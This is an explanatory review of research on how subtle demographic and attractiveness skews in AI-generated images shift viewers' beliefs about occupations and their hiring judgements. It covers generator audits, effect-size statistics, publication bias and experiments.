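# How large are persuasion effects from subtle skews in AI-generated imagery?

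## What is a subtle skew, and how is its effect measured?

Text-to-image generators turn a written request, such as "a photo of an engineer at work", into a picture. This request leaves nearly everything unspecified, including the engineer's sex, age, skin colour and expression, the light, and the state of the office. The generator fills in these details, and tends to do so in the same way each time. The images then appear in lecture slides, advertisements, news illustrations and social media feeds. The persuasion effect of this kind of skew is how much, if at all, it changes what viewers believe or feel. Few experiments have tested this directly with AI images, so much of the evidence comes from older research on image search, press photographs, television and advertising.

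A subtle skew is a systematic tilt across a set of images that each look ordinary. Suppose a teacher asks an image generator for ten pictures of engineers and gets nine men and one woman. No single picture is wrong, because each shows a plausible engineer and none is presented as a specific person. The skew is noticeable only if someone counts, and a pupil who sees one slide a week probably won't.

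Deepfakes and false captions contain claims that a fact-checker can refute. A deepfake shows an identifiable person doing or saying something they never did, and a false caption ties a genuine photograph to the wrong event. The ten engineers contain no such claim, so checking them one at a time would find nothing false.

The set is skewed only relative to a baseline, so a figure for skew means little unless the baseline is named. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compare against US labour statistics, in which 16% of engineers are women. A set in which nine engineers in ten are men is therefore close to the US workforce but far from an even split. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compare generated faces with census figures but decline to call the census the right target. They note that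 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that matched this figure would be accurate but would also repeat a history of exclusion.

### Who appears, and how they look

The engineers are an example of composition skew, a tilt in who or what appears. Portrayal skew is a tilt in how a person, group or issue is shown. For example, one candidate might have bags under the eyes in every picture while the rival stands in morning light, or one neighbourhood might always have litter on the pavement. Composition skew is easier to measure because an auditor can count faces and compare the count with workforce data, whereas there is no such data on how tired a candidate looks on an average day. Audits have therefore mostly counted people, though Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, found that generators make people better-looking than photographs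 do, even when the prompt doesn't mention looks.

Nobody need intend a skew. One source is the training data: a model that has learned from lopsided pictures can produce lopsided pictures. Another is the tuning that developers do afterwards so that users like the output, which Alvero and colleagues give as a reason to expect attractive faces. The training data alone cannot account for everything. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, took 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the collection of web images on which Stability AI trained its generator Stable Diffusion XL. In that sample 63% of the people were White and the sexes were equal. The generator's own output was less White than the sample and markedly more male. (The sample is a sliver of the collection, and pictures captioned "person" may differ from the rest of it,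 so the comparison cannot locate the cause.)

Deliberate skew is easy to produce. AlDahoul and colleagues trained twelve small add-ons for Stable Diffusion XL, one for each pairing of six racial groups and two sexes. For each image, their program picks an add-on at random, weighted by the shares the user wants. They aimed for equal shares, but the method works for any target, including 90% men. Ordinary users can get cruder control by adding a sentence to the prompt. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added a diversity instruction to a request for a chief executive. The share of women rose from 0% to 100% with xAI's Grok-2, but the same kind of instruction lowered it from 56% to 33% with Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev. They made only ten images per condition, so the FLUX.1-dev shift could be noise, but the Grok-2 shift could not. Even without changing the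 prompt, someone could generate a hundred pictures and publish only the ten that suit them.

Viewers can't tell from the images alone whether a skew was deliberate. A set showing nine men and one woman could result from a developer's oversight, a user's request, or an editor discarding the other pictures.

### How skewed current generators are

The simplest test is to prompt for a person without specifying who. AlDahoul and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times. Their classifier labelled 47% of the faces White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian, and 65% male. The direction of the racial skew depends on the baseline, because 47% is below the White share of the US population but far above the White share of the world's. The male majority is a skew by either standard. When they named a profession instead, men made up about 90% or more of the images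 for 16 of 25 professions, including doctor and professor.

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models show less gender skew. They ran four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations with five neutral phrasings each, producing 8,000 images. An automatic classifier labelled 76.4% of the people male, with 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for XL and 70.1% for 3 Medium. Half of the occupations have been held mostly by men and half mostly by women, and in US workforce figures the 20 average almost exactly 50% women, so a generator that mirrored the workforce would have produced about half men. The largest gaps were in occupations such as scientist and social worker. Scientists are 48% women in the labour statistics but were between 1% and 18% women in the images, and social workers are 82% women in the workforce but were 22% women in version 2.1. Programmers came out almost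 all male, but the gap was smaller because most programmers are men.

The study has two limitations. The classifier was trained on real photographs, and one author checked it by eye on only 50 images, agreeing with it on 48. All four models are also open models that most people no longer encounter in consumer products. Gupta and Brown did test OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations, with 20 images per occupation, and got 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the open models.

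Audits of more recent commercial systems still find the tilt, though its direction depends on the product. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 images each with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four neutral prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Software labelled over 96% of the faces White. Women made up 93.7% of the Google images and 29.4% of the OpenAI ones. For "a person", men made up 1.0% of the Google images and 63.7% of the OpenAI ones. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt, as GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and women 72.5% of the time for "someone".

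The same model can also be skewed in one kind of picture and balanced in another. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from university course material and ran each ten times. All 64 lone programmers that GPT Image 2 produced were men, while its pictures of people programming together showed 114 men and 105 women. Men earn about three quarters of US computer science degrees, so relative to that baseline the single portraits overrepresent men and the group pictures underrepresent them. Whatever the developers did to balance group pictures has not balanced the single portraits, which are perhaps more common on slides.

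Race follows a similarly uneven pattern. Mucher and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and compared the results with US census data. All three generators showed too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Black Forest Labs' FLUX Schnell showed too many White people, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo showed too few. Their summary measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the racial shares in the images and in the census. It equals the fraction of images one would have to swap to make the two match. The distance averaged 0.31 for Imagen and FLUX and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. Another AI model classified the faces by race and was unreliable on Hispanic faces, so the second decimal place can't be trusted.

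Smaller audits have found similar skews. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), 73.9% of 134 Midjourney images made from neutral occupation prompts showed a man. In *BAFIS* (2026), DALL-E 3 was balanced between men and women and Playground v2.5 produced about 70% men, while every model skewed towards White faces. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) scores images for stereotyping from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 had the highest average of four generators, 3.49, even though it also followed the prompt most often, in 99.6% of images.

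Composition skews of 20 percentage points or more against a sensible baseline are common. But people who see images from several products see a mixture in which some of the skews cancel out, so an experiment that shows people a uniformly skewed set may not reflect what they ordinarily see. A single actor who picks the images, however, can keep the skew uniform.

### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

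A pupil who has seen the nine male engineers might change in several ways, which studies often fail to distinguish. She might lower her estimate of the share of engineers who are women, which is a frequency belief (a belief about how common something is). She might think less well of female engineers, which is a change in attitude (a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a person, group or policy). Or she might not apply for an engineering course, which is behaviour.

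Estimates, attitudes and behaviour need not move together. Pictures are weak evidence of how common something is, so we would expect people who learn from what they see to change their estimates. Attitudes also depend on family, politics and the people someone knows, and behaviour depends on attitudes as well as grades, money and deadlines. So a finding that skewed images move estimates by several points doesn't prove that they move votes, and a null result on votes doesn't show that estimates stayed the same. AlDahoul and colleagues tested their Stable Diffusion faces in a survey experiment, which can measure what people say about groups but not what they later do. Economists have tended to measure behaviour instead. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) leaves out research whose outcomes are mainly self-reported attitudes and covers only purchases, votes and donations.

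### Putting a size on an effect

The most common measure in psychology is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). Suppose a group that sees skewed pictures of engineers guesses that 21% of engineers are women, while a group that sees balanced pictures guesses 24%. If guesses typically spread by 15 points, d = 3/15 = 0.2. In a better-informed audience whose guesses spread by 6 points, the same three-point difference would give d = 0.5. One weakness of d is that two studies with identical shifts can report different values, because d measures the effect relative to how much people's answers already vary.

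The correlation r measures the strength of a linear association from -1 to 1. In an experiment with two equal groups, it is the correlation between group membership and the answer, and the two measures convert exactly:

r = d / √(d² + 4)  and  d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.107 converts to d = 2r/√(1 − r²) = 0.214/0.994, or about 0.215. Squaring r gives 0.0114, which means the pictures account for about 1% of the variance, or differences between people.

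Neither number measures how many people changed their minds. Estimating that requires a threshold. Suppose opinion follows a bell curve and everyone above some point says yes. An effect of d = 0.1 shifts the whole curve by a tenth of a standard deviation. If half the public already said yes, the share rises to 54%, a shift of four percentage points. If only 10% said yes, it rises by just under two points, because fewer people are near the threshold. Some researchers treat the yes-or-no answer itself as the scale, and then d = 0.1 comes to five points when half the public says yes. The table gives the conversions and a column on sample size.

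| d | r | Share of variance | Rise from 50% | Rise from 10% | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.06% | 2.0 points | 0.9 points | 6,280 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 4.0 points | 1.9 points | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1% | 7.9 points | 4.0 points | 393 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 6% | 19.1 points | 11.7 points | 63 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 14% | 28.8 points | 21.5 points | 25 |

Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) gives his corresponding benchmarks for r as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The two sets don't match. As the table shows, a medium d of 0.5 converts to an r of 0.24, which is below the benchmark for a medium r. Cohen said that the benchmarks rested on little more than his intuition. It is better to ignore the labels and use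 the points.

For votes, purchases and other yes-or-no behaviour, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changes:

persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, eT and eC are the shares of each group whom the message reached, and y0 is the share who would have acted with no message. Since nobody observes y0 directly, researchers usually use yC instead. Suppose a campaign fills a town's feeds with pictures of a run-down district, and 40% of residents see them. Later, 32% of residents sign a petition to demolish the district, compared with 30% in a similar town where nobody saw the pictures. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.02/0.4 × 1/0.7, or about 7%. This is higher than the two-point difference between the towns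 because the rate counts only residents who saw the pictures and would not have signed anyway.

The adjustment can be large. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailer reaches 10% of voters and raises turnout by one percentage point in a population where 80% would vote anyway, which gives a persuasion rate of 50%. In the 1920s, the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent people a card reminding them to register. Registration was 42% among those who got the card and 33% among those who did not, a persuasion rate of 13.4%. When the number of people who saw a message is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group saw it, which makes the result a lower bound.

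But the formula also assumes that exposure is random and that everyone is equally persuadable, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that it often overstates the true causal rate. Persuasion rates and values of d are also not interchangeable. If everyone is exposed, d = 0.1 corresponds to a persuasion rate of about 8% when half the public already agrees and about 2% when a tenth does.

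### Why small studies overstate effects

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size, meaning that it gets a result that would occur less than 5% of the time by luck alone. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which takes about 15.7/d² people in each of two equal groups, or 1,570 per group for d = 0.1 and 63 for d = 0.5. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample needed. (*Accuracy when inferential statistics are used as measurement tools* gives 393, 64 and 26 per group for Cohen's small, medium and large effects; the last two are one higher than in the table because of a correction for small samples.)

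Suppose that skewed pictures have a true effect of d = 0.1 and a laboratory tests it with 63 people per group. The standard error is about 0.18, so an estimate has to reach 0.35 to count as significant, and the study has about a 9% chance of getting there. If it does, the estimate is at least three and a half times too large, and on average more than four times too large. About one in fifteen of the significant results would even point the wrong way. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* repeats a phrase for such findings, "too big to be true". Publication bias can inflate the average published effect without any misconduct, because striking results are published more often than null ones. Here, it is enough that the significant result gets written up and the other ten or so studies do not. Adequate samples reduce the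 problem, but even at 80% power the significant estimates average about an eighth too high.

The literature fits this account. In a random sample of psychology papers, *Publication Bias in Psychology* found a correlation of -0.54 between sample size and effect size, and about three times as many results that just reached significance as just missed it. Schäfer and Schwarz compared 900 effects from ordinary papers with 93 from preregistered ones, whose researchers had publicly fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The median r was 0.36 in the ordinary papers and 0.16 in the preregistered ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in the kind of study, since the preregistered papers had almost no clinical samples and far more comparisons between separate groups.

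Replication avoids that objection because it repeats the same study. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 published claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. About half of the papers replicated. The median r fell from 0.25 to 0.10, equivalent to a fall from d = 0.52 to d = 0.20. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the project picked only claims with positive original results, but journal readers face the same selection. The effect size from an older, small study of pictures and opinion that was not preregistered deserves a discount of about half, and perhaps more.

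The smallest effect worth detecting depends on the purpose of the study. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) treats d = 0.4 as a good first estimate of the smallest effect of interest in psychology. That threshold is reasonable for a laboratory testing a theory on a limited budget, but it is too high for studying propaganda. In an evenly divided public of ten million, a lasting effect of d = 0.1 would move about 400,000 people to the other side of a question, and an experiment with 63 people per group would miss it nine times out of ten.

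## Do skewed pictures change beliefs about who does what?

Skewed pictures are most likely to change beliefs about frequency, such as how many engineers are women. Several research groups have tested this by showing people pictures of workers in a known mix of sexes or races and then asking who does the job. Answers usually move towards the mix in the pictures, by a few percentage points for jobs that people know and much further for jobs they have never heard of.

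### Jobs that people already know

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) worked with Google image results. They asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to estimate the percentage of women in an occupation. They mixed in distraction questions about the job's usual education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later they invited the same people back and showed them a page of eight pictures for that occupation, with the share of women varying across pages from none to all. Participants chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation, rated the page, and answered the original questions again.

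Kay and colleagues summarise the result as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread. The figure comes from a regression that predicts the second estimate from the pictures and the first estimate:

second estimate = 0.074 + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures + 0.803 × first estimate

The 7% is the weight of the pictures in the later opinion. An estimate moves by seven percentage points only if the page goes from all men to all women. Going from 10% women to 50% moves it by 0.070 × 40, or 2.8 points. The standard error on the weight is 0.024, so going from all men to all women could plausibly move an estimate by 2 to 12 points.

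For someone who first guessed that 20% of the people in a job are women, the formula predicts a second guess of 23.5% after an all-male page and 30.5% after an all-female page. The guess can rise even after eight pictures of men because first guesses are noisy, and someone who guesses low on one day tends to guess higher on another, whatever they see in between. Every returning participant saw pictures, so there is no untreated group to compare with, and only the seven-point gap between the pages can be attributed to the pictures.

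The weight is small partly because people started out well informed. Their first estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation in women's actual shares across occupations. The skew in Google's results at the time was also small. For a job split evenly between the sexes, about 45% of the people pictured were women. With a weight of 0.070, that five-point skew changes an estimate by about a third of a point. Image generators can be much more skewed. Gupta and Brown found that 22% of the social workers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 were women, compared with 82% in the workforce. With the same weight, a single page of those images would lower an estimate by about four points compared with an accurate page.

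Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used the skew already present in Google's results. They recruited 423 participants from a nationally representative US sample. One group looked up 22 occupations from a list of 54, such as astronaut, dressmaker and poet, and uploaded a picture for each. Another group did the same with written descriptions from Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from -1 (female) to 1 (male). The researchers then ignored the sign, so ratings of -0.6 and 0.6 counted as equally strong associations.

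The picture group's associations were 0.06 stronger on average than those of the text and control groups, which were almost identical to each other. The scale is two units long, so 0.06 is 3% of its length, roughly equivalent to a three-point change in an estimated percentage. The difference was much larger for a few occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was -0.32 in the text group and -0.62 in the picture group.

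Pictures may have had more effect because a text can describe a doctor without mentioning sex, whereas a photograph usually shows it. The uploaded pictures were more gendered than the uploaded texts by 0.42, and about a seventh of that difference appeared in the ratings. This isn't the whole explanation, because even among people whose uploads specified a sex, ratings averaged 0.41 for pictures and 0.35 for texts.

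Participants in Guilbeault and colleagues' study chose their own pictures, which complicates the result. In another of their experiments, Kay and colleagues found that people asked to pick one picture for a presentation favoured the sex that dominates the occupation. An upload therefore partly reflects what the person already thought, and someone who has just picked a man to stand for "programmer" may rate programmers as more male without having learned anything. Guilbeault and colleagues describe the mechanism as priming. The 0.06 they report probably combines learning and reminding, and the design can't separate the two.

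They also gave participants an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words when, for example, men share a key with science and women share one with the liberal arts. The picture group's bias score was 0.11 higher than the control group's but only 0.05 higher than the text group's, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.09). Three days later, the picture group was still the only one with a stronger implicit bias than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive because the scores were less stable across their two studies than the ratings.

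Nearly all of this work is about gender. Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the audit of Google's results and added race. In a job where 22% of workers are people of colour, they made up 16% of the people pictured. Women made up 42% of the people pictured for an evenly split job, so little had improved since 2015. The researchers then showed people search results with varying proportions of women and people of colour, and asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it. Both proportions affected the answers, as did the viewer's own race and gender. A sense of belonging is closer to a career decision than an estimate of percentages is, and an average over all viewers could hide a larger effect on the people the pictures leave out.

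Age is another possible skew. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes a 2025 analysis of 1.4 million online images, in which women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. The same team had ChatGPT write and rate about 35,000 résumés. It made the women slightly younger and less experienced, and rated older men as better candidates. A set of pictures with equal numbers of men and women can therefore still suggest that the men are senior.

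### Jobs that people have never heard of

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 people what looked like Google image results for chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig maker), trades chosen because few Americans know what they are. Each participant saw nine men for every woman for some trades and equal numbers for others. The ratios were realistic, since a Google search for "person" returned about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

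Before and after seeing the page, participants were asked whether, for example, a peruker is more likely to be a man or a woman. Beforehand, they chose "woman" a little under 40% of the time. Afterwards, they chose it 58% of the time for trades with balanced pages and 31% of the time for trades with male-dominated pages. This 27-point gap is a d of about 0.57, calculated on the two-option answers. The pages' effect did not differ reliably between male and female participants.

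Nearly all of the change in people's answers came from the balanced pages. After the male-dominated pages, answers shifted so little that chance could explain it. Vlasceanu and Amodio take this to mean that those pages reinforced an assumption people already held. But more than a third of the answers had named a woman beforehand, so that share could have dropped substantially. In another experiment, with 137 people, they replaced the balanced pages with pages that were 70% women. The female-dominated pages shifted answers by 32 points and the male-dominated pages by 11, and this time both shifts were clearly larger than chance would explain.

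The researchers then asked participants whom they would hire for each trade, showing them photographs of one man and one woman. The published test statistics imply that participants chose the woman about 64% of the time after seeing balanced pages and 39% after seeing male-dominated ones. When another 128 people saw pages with either 90% men or 70% women, the gap was 33 percentage points.

Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring came from a change in participants' beliefs about who typically does the job. This estimate is weaker evidence than the hiring gap itself because the researchers randomised the pages but not the beliefs. A participant who had just said that perukers are usually men might also have picked the man only to be consistent.

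### Pictures from image generators

These experiments used ordinary photographs from the web. AlDahoul and colleagues ran the closest test of AI images, with six pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, or from their own more balanced versions of it, for each participant. They asked four questions, each in a separate study:

- What percentage of chefs, dietitians or journalists in the US are White? Participants had seen six White people, or one person from each of six racial groups.
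- What percentage of accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? Participants had seen six men, or three men and three women.
- What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? Participants had seen six bearded men, or men with varying facial hair.
- What percentage of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? Participants had seen six women with covered hair, or three with and three without.

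For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures, and this baseline shows whether the skewed set or the balanced set changed people's estimates. The balanced sets lowered estimates on all four questions. The skewed sets raised them on all but one, the share of workers who are White. AlDahoul and colleagues published box plots and significance levels but not the average shifts, so their results support the direction of the effect but don't establish its size.

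They also told half the participants that an AI had made the pictures and the other half that an artist had. The label made no detectable difference for either skewed or balanced pictures. But neither label described the pictures as photographs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether people would learn more from pictures they believed to be real.

An AI label did matter in a different kind of task. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people judge whether twelve faces looked sadder or happier on average, then showed them the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". Over 300 rounds, participants' own first answers drifted the same way, from 50% "sad" before any exposure to the AI to 61% in the last block. The drift was smaller when the researchers presented the same AI's answers as another person's.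 This doesn't contradict the null result for pictures, because people use the label to decide how far to trust an answer that could be wrong, and they have less use for it when looking at a picture of an accountant, which isn't an answer to anything.

Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment with Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of them White men. They conclude that people who repeatedly encounter biased AI output, including output from a real image generator, become more biased.

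A skewed supply also affects which pictures people pass on. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* covers 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva, and five preregistered experiments run in 2024 and 2025 with 2,994 US adults. When fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped, people made fewer biased choices, partly because nobody can choose a female engineer if none is shown. Making people aware of the stereotyping did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. Someone who knows that a generator is skewed can still put a stereotypical engineer on a slide for others to see.

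### Why unfamiliar jobs move more

The experiments compared skews of different sizes, so the table divides each effect by the size of the skew that produced it. Guilbeault and colleagues used a scale from -1 to 1, so the table halves their differences to convert the scale to percentages.

| Experiment | Jobs | Gap between picture sets | Gap between answers | Answer gap per 10 points of skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
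| Kay and colleagues | Familiar | 100 points (all men or all women) | 7 points in estimated share of women | 0.7 points |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Mostly familiar | 21 points (pictures or texts) | 3 points in strength of association | 1.4 points |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio, typical worker | Obscure | 40 points (90% or 50% men) | 27 points in share answering "a woman" | 6.8 points |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio, hiring | Obscure | 40 points (90% or 50% men) | 25 points in share choosing the woman | 6.2 points |

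The last column differs by a factor of almost ten between the first row and the third. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers asked the question. A two-option question exaggerates small changes near the middle, because someone whose estimate of the share of perukers who are women rises from 48% to 52% switches answers. Suppose guesses about a job average 45% women, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone's guess rose by 2.8 points, as Kay and colleagues' formula predicts for the same pages, the share of people answering "a woman" would rise by about seven points. Vlasceanu and Amodio found a gap of 27 points, so the question format accounts for perhaps a quarter of it.

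Prior knowledge is the natural explanation for much of the rest. One can think of what a person already knows about a job as equivalent to having seen some number of pictures, N. If the person then sees n more, a sensible new estimate is the average over all of them:

new estimate = (N × old estimate + n × share in the new pictures) / (N + n)

If N is large, a page of new pictures hardly changes beliefs. In Kay and colleagues' regression, pictures and prior beliefs have a combined weight of 0.873, of which the pictures account for 0.070, or 8%. Each page had eight pictures, so N is about 92, meaning people behaved as if what they already knew about nurses or pilots counted as much as about 92 pictures.

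Suppose someone believes that 40% of perukers are women, and that this belief carries as much weight as two pictures. Seeing ten pictures with one woman would lower the estimate to 15%, and seeing ten with five women would raise it to 48%, a gap of 33 points. For a job where the same 40% belief carries as much weight as a hundred pictures, those two sets of pictures would produce estimates of 37% and 41%, a gap of less than four points.

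The averaging rule also implies that a set of pictures shifts people's beliefs only to the extent that it differs from them. That may be why six White chefs did not reliably raise estimates of the White share. Most people probably think of American chefs as mostly White already, so a set with one White chef in six differed more from their beliefs than a set with six.

But the rule doesn't fit every result. After seeing a page with nine men for every woman, participants still named a woman in 31% of answers. If people know almost nothing about perukers, nearly everyone should have answered "a man". Some participants may not have looked closely, and some may have disliked giving the stereotyped answer, whatever the page showed.

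### Guessing the purpose, answering at once, and small samples

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answer they think the researchers want. This is a serious worry with the study by AlDahoul and colleagues, who had people record the age, gender and race of each face before asking what percentage of chefs are White or what percentage of tailors are men. A participant who has just typed "White" six times can easily guess the purpose of the final question.

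Vlasceanu and Amodio asked the same question immediately before and after the pictures, and each person saw both balanced and lopsided pages. Their hiring result also looks a little suspicious because women got 64% of the choices after pages split evenly between men and women, which give no reason to prefer women. Perhaps the photographs of the female applicants were more appealing, which would raise women's share in both conditions without changing the gap between them. Or perhaps participants noticed that some pages had unusually many women for an old trade, and chose as they thought the researchers wanted.

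Kay and colleagues did the most to hide their study's purpose, with distraction questions, a cover task and a two-week wait, and they found the smallest effect. They also used familiar jobs, and either feature could explain the small effect, so it doesn't show that guessing the purpose explains the larger effects in other studies. An experiment on obscure trades with the purpose well hidden would settle this. Guessing is less of a concern for Guilbeault and colleagues, because their control group rated occupations on the same gender scale and differed only in what it uploaded, so it had much the same chance to guess.

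A bigger gap in the evidence is that all of these experiments on occupations asked the main question within minutes of showing the pictures, often on the next screen. The three-day follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues used only the implicit test, which measures how fast people pair words, not what share of engineers they believe to be women. None of the estimates in the table therefore shows that a shift in frequency beliefs lasts overnight. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) argues that short-term shifts may add up because people see so much visual media. That could be true, but a single measurement straight after exposure can't test it.

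Kay and colleagues' weight of 0.070 is just under three standard errors from zero, and their paper mentions no preregistration. If the true weight were half as large, a study of this precision would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant effect, and any significant estimate would have been too high. It is therefore reasonable to place 0.070 in the upper middle of the plausible range for one page of pictures and a familiar job.

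Vlasceanu and Amodio preregistered their experiments and recruited enough people to detect a within-person effect of d = 0.25. Their hiring gap is about six standard errors from zero, so chance can't have inflated it much. The gap is large because they picked jobs people knew nothing about, and it would be a mistake to apply it to doctors or engineers.

Small samples in the study by AlDahoul and colleagues matter most for its null result on labels. The researchers planned for an effect of d = 0.5 and assumed that the same people would see every set of pictures, but in the experiment different people saw different sets. If each condition had about 135 participants, like the baseline groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.34 or more, which is five points if guesses have a standard deviation of 15 points. It would probably have missed the difference if a label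 had halved a seven-point effect. The result rules out a large effect of telling people that pictures come from an AI, but is consistent with a modest one.

### Persuasion or reasonable inference?

Someone who knows nothing about perukers and sees pictures of nine men and one woman can reasonably conclude that most perukers are men. Suppose the pictures were a random sample of the trade. Exactly one of the ten would show a woman about 39% of the time if a tenth of perukers were women, and about 1% of the time if half were. The result is about forty times as likely in the first case, so it is strong evidence for that case over the second.

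The weak point is the assumption of random sampling. If an editor would have chosen nine men whatever the truth, the viewer should learn nothing from the page. So how much people should change their beliefs depends on where they think the pictures came from. Vlasceanu and Amodio told participants that the pictures were Google results, and most people reasonably assume that Google isn't trying to mislead them about the gender of wigmakers. On this view, the participants reasoned well from results that the researchers had manipulated.

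This account predicts that people will discount pictures that an artist made up, and perhaps pictures from an AI as well. AlDahoul and colleagues come close to testing this. Participants who saw the pictures gave different answers from people who saw none, whichever of the two labels they read. They may have assumed that the artist or the AI had copied the real mix of people. Or the pictures may have made White chefs or male tailors easier to call to mind, which would shift an estimate without any reasoning about evidence. The second possibility fits the ordinary sense of persuasion better, and it would be harder to correct, because explaining how the pictures were made would not remove them from memory. Telling viewers that someone had chosen the set to be lopsided would distinguish the two, but none of the experiments that measured beliefs did this.

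Which account is right may not matter much to someone trying to spread a belief, because a viewer who reasons carefully from a doctored sample ends up with the same false estimate as one who doesn't reason at all. But it does matter for correcting the belief. If people are drawing inferences, telling them that the set is unrepresentative or showing them the real figure should help. The averaging rule suggests that the real figure would work well, since a labour statistic covers far more people than any page of pictures.

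The hiring choices are harder to justify as inference, because even if nine perukers in ten are men, that is weak evidence about which of two applicants would make better wigs. But participants had only two photographs to go on, with no work history, for a job they had first heard of minutes earlier, and nothing depended on their answer. The sex ratio on a page of pictures should matter less to an employer who has read both applicants' CVs. The 25-point gap is best read as an estimate of how much a skewed page can affect a choice between two strangers when the chooser knows almost nothing else.

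## Do small changes in how people look change how they are judged?

Pictures can also affect what viewers think of individual people. A portrayal skew might come from a generator that makes every face a little more attractive, or from a campaign that uses the darkest photographs of its opponent. The most direct evidence about AI images concerns attractiveness, because Alvero and colleagues measured both the size of that skew and its effect on viewers.

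### Attractive AI faces and real job candidates

Alvero and colleagues gave 27 image generators the same prompts, most of which named an ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation such as nurse or lawyer. They mixed a sample of the resulting faces with photographs of real people and asked 550 US adults to rate each one from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) to 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5).

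They also scored every face with software trained to predict people's ratings. By these scores, newer generators flatter less, but the human raters disagreed. In their ratings, Midjourney's margin over the photographs grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. The two main scoring programs also gave White faces higher scores than Black ones, and the gap was two to three times as large in the generated pictures as in the photographs, so generators seem to flatter White people most. The generated faces' margin in the software scores depended on the photographs used for comparison, and it shrank by more than half or disappeared against two collections assembled for research on facial beauty.

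In the experiment, 570 other US adults played recruiters for a job as a "customer success associate". Each first rated the same four applicants, which let the researchers adjust for how harsh each rater was, and then rated 20 more. Twelve of these had photographs of real people and were identical for everyone. For the other eight, one group saw ordinary photographs, another saw the same photographs with smoother and brighter skin, and the third saw AI faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. All three groups saw the same written qualifications.

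People who had seen the AI faces rated the twelve real applicants 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, both on seven-point scales. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the applicants, compared with 77.4% for people who had seen ordinary photographs (d = 0.15). Retouched photographs made no difference.

The likely explanation is a contrast effect, in which people judge something relative to what they have just seen. A hireability score of 5 out of 7 has no fixed meaning, so raters compare each applicant with the others. An ordinary face looks plainer after several very attractive ones, and because people tend to credit good-looking strangers with competence and honesty, the plainer applicant seems a little less hireable. Estimates of how common something is move in the opposite direction, towards what the pictures show. The AI-faced applicants also gained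 0.16 points on hireability, so applicants with ordinary photographs fell behind both because their own ratings dropped and because their competitors' ratings rose.

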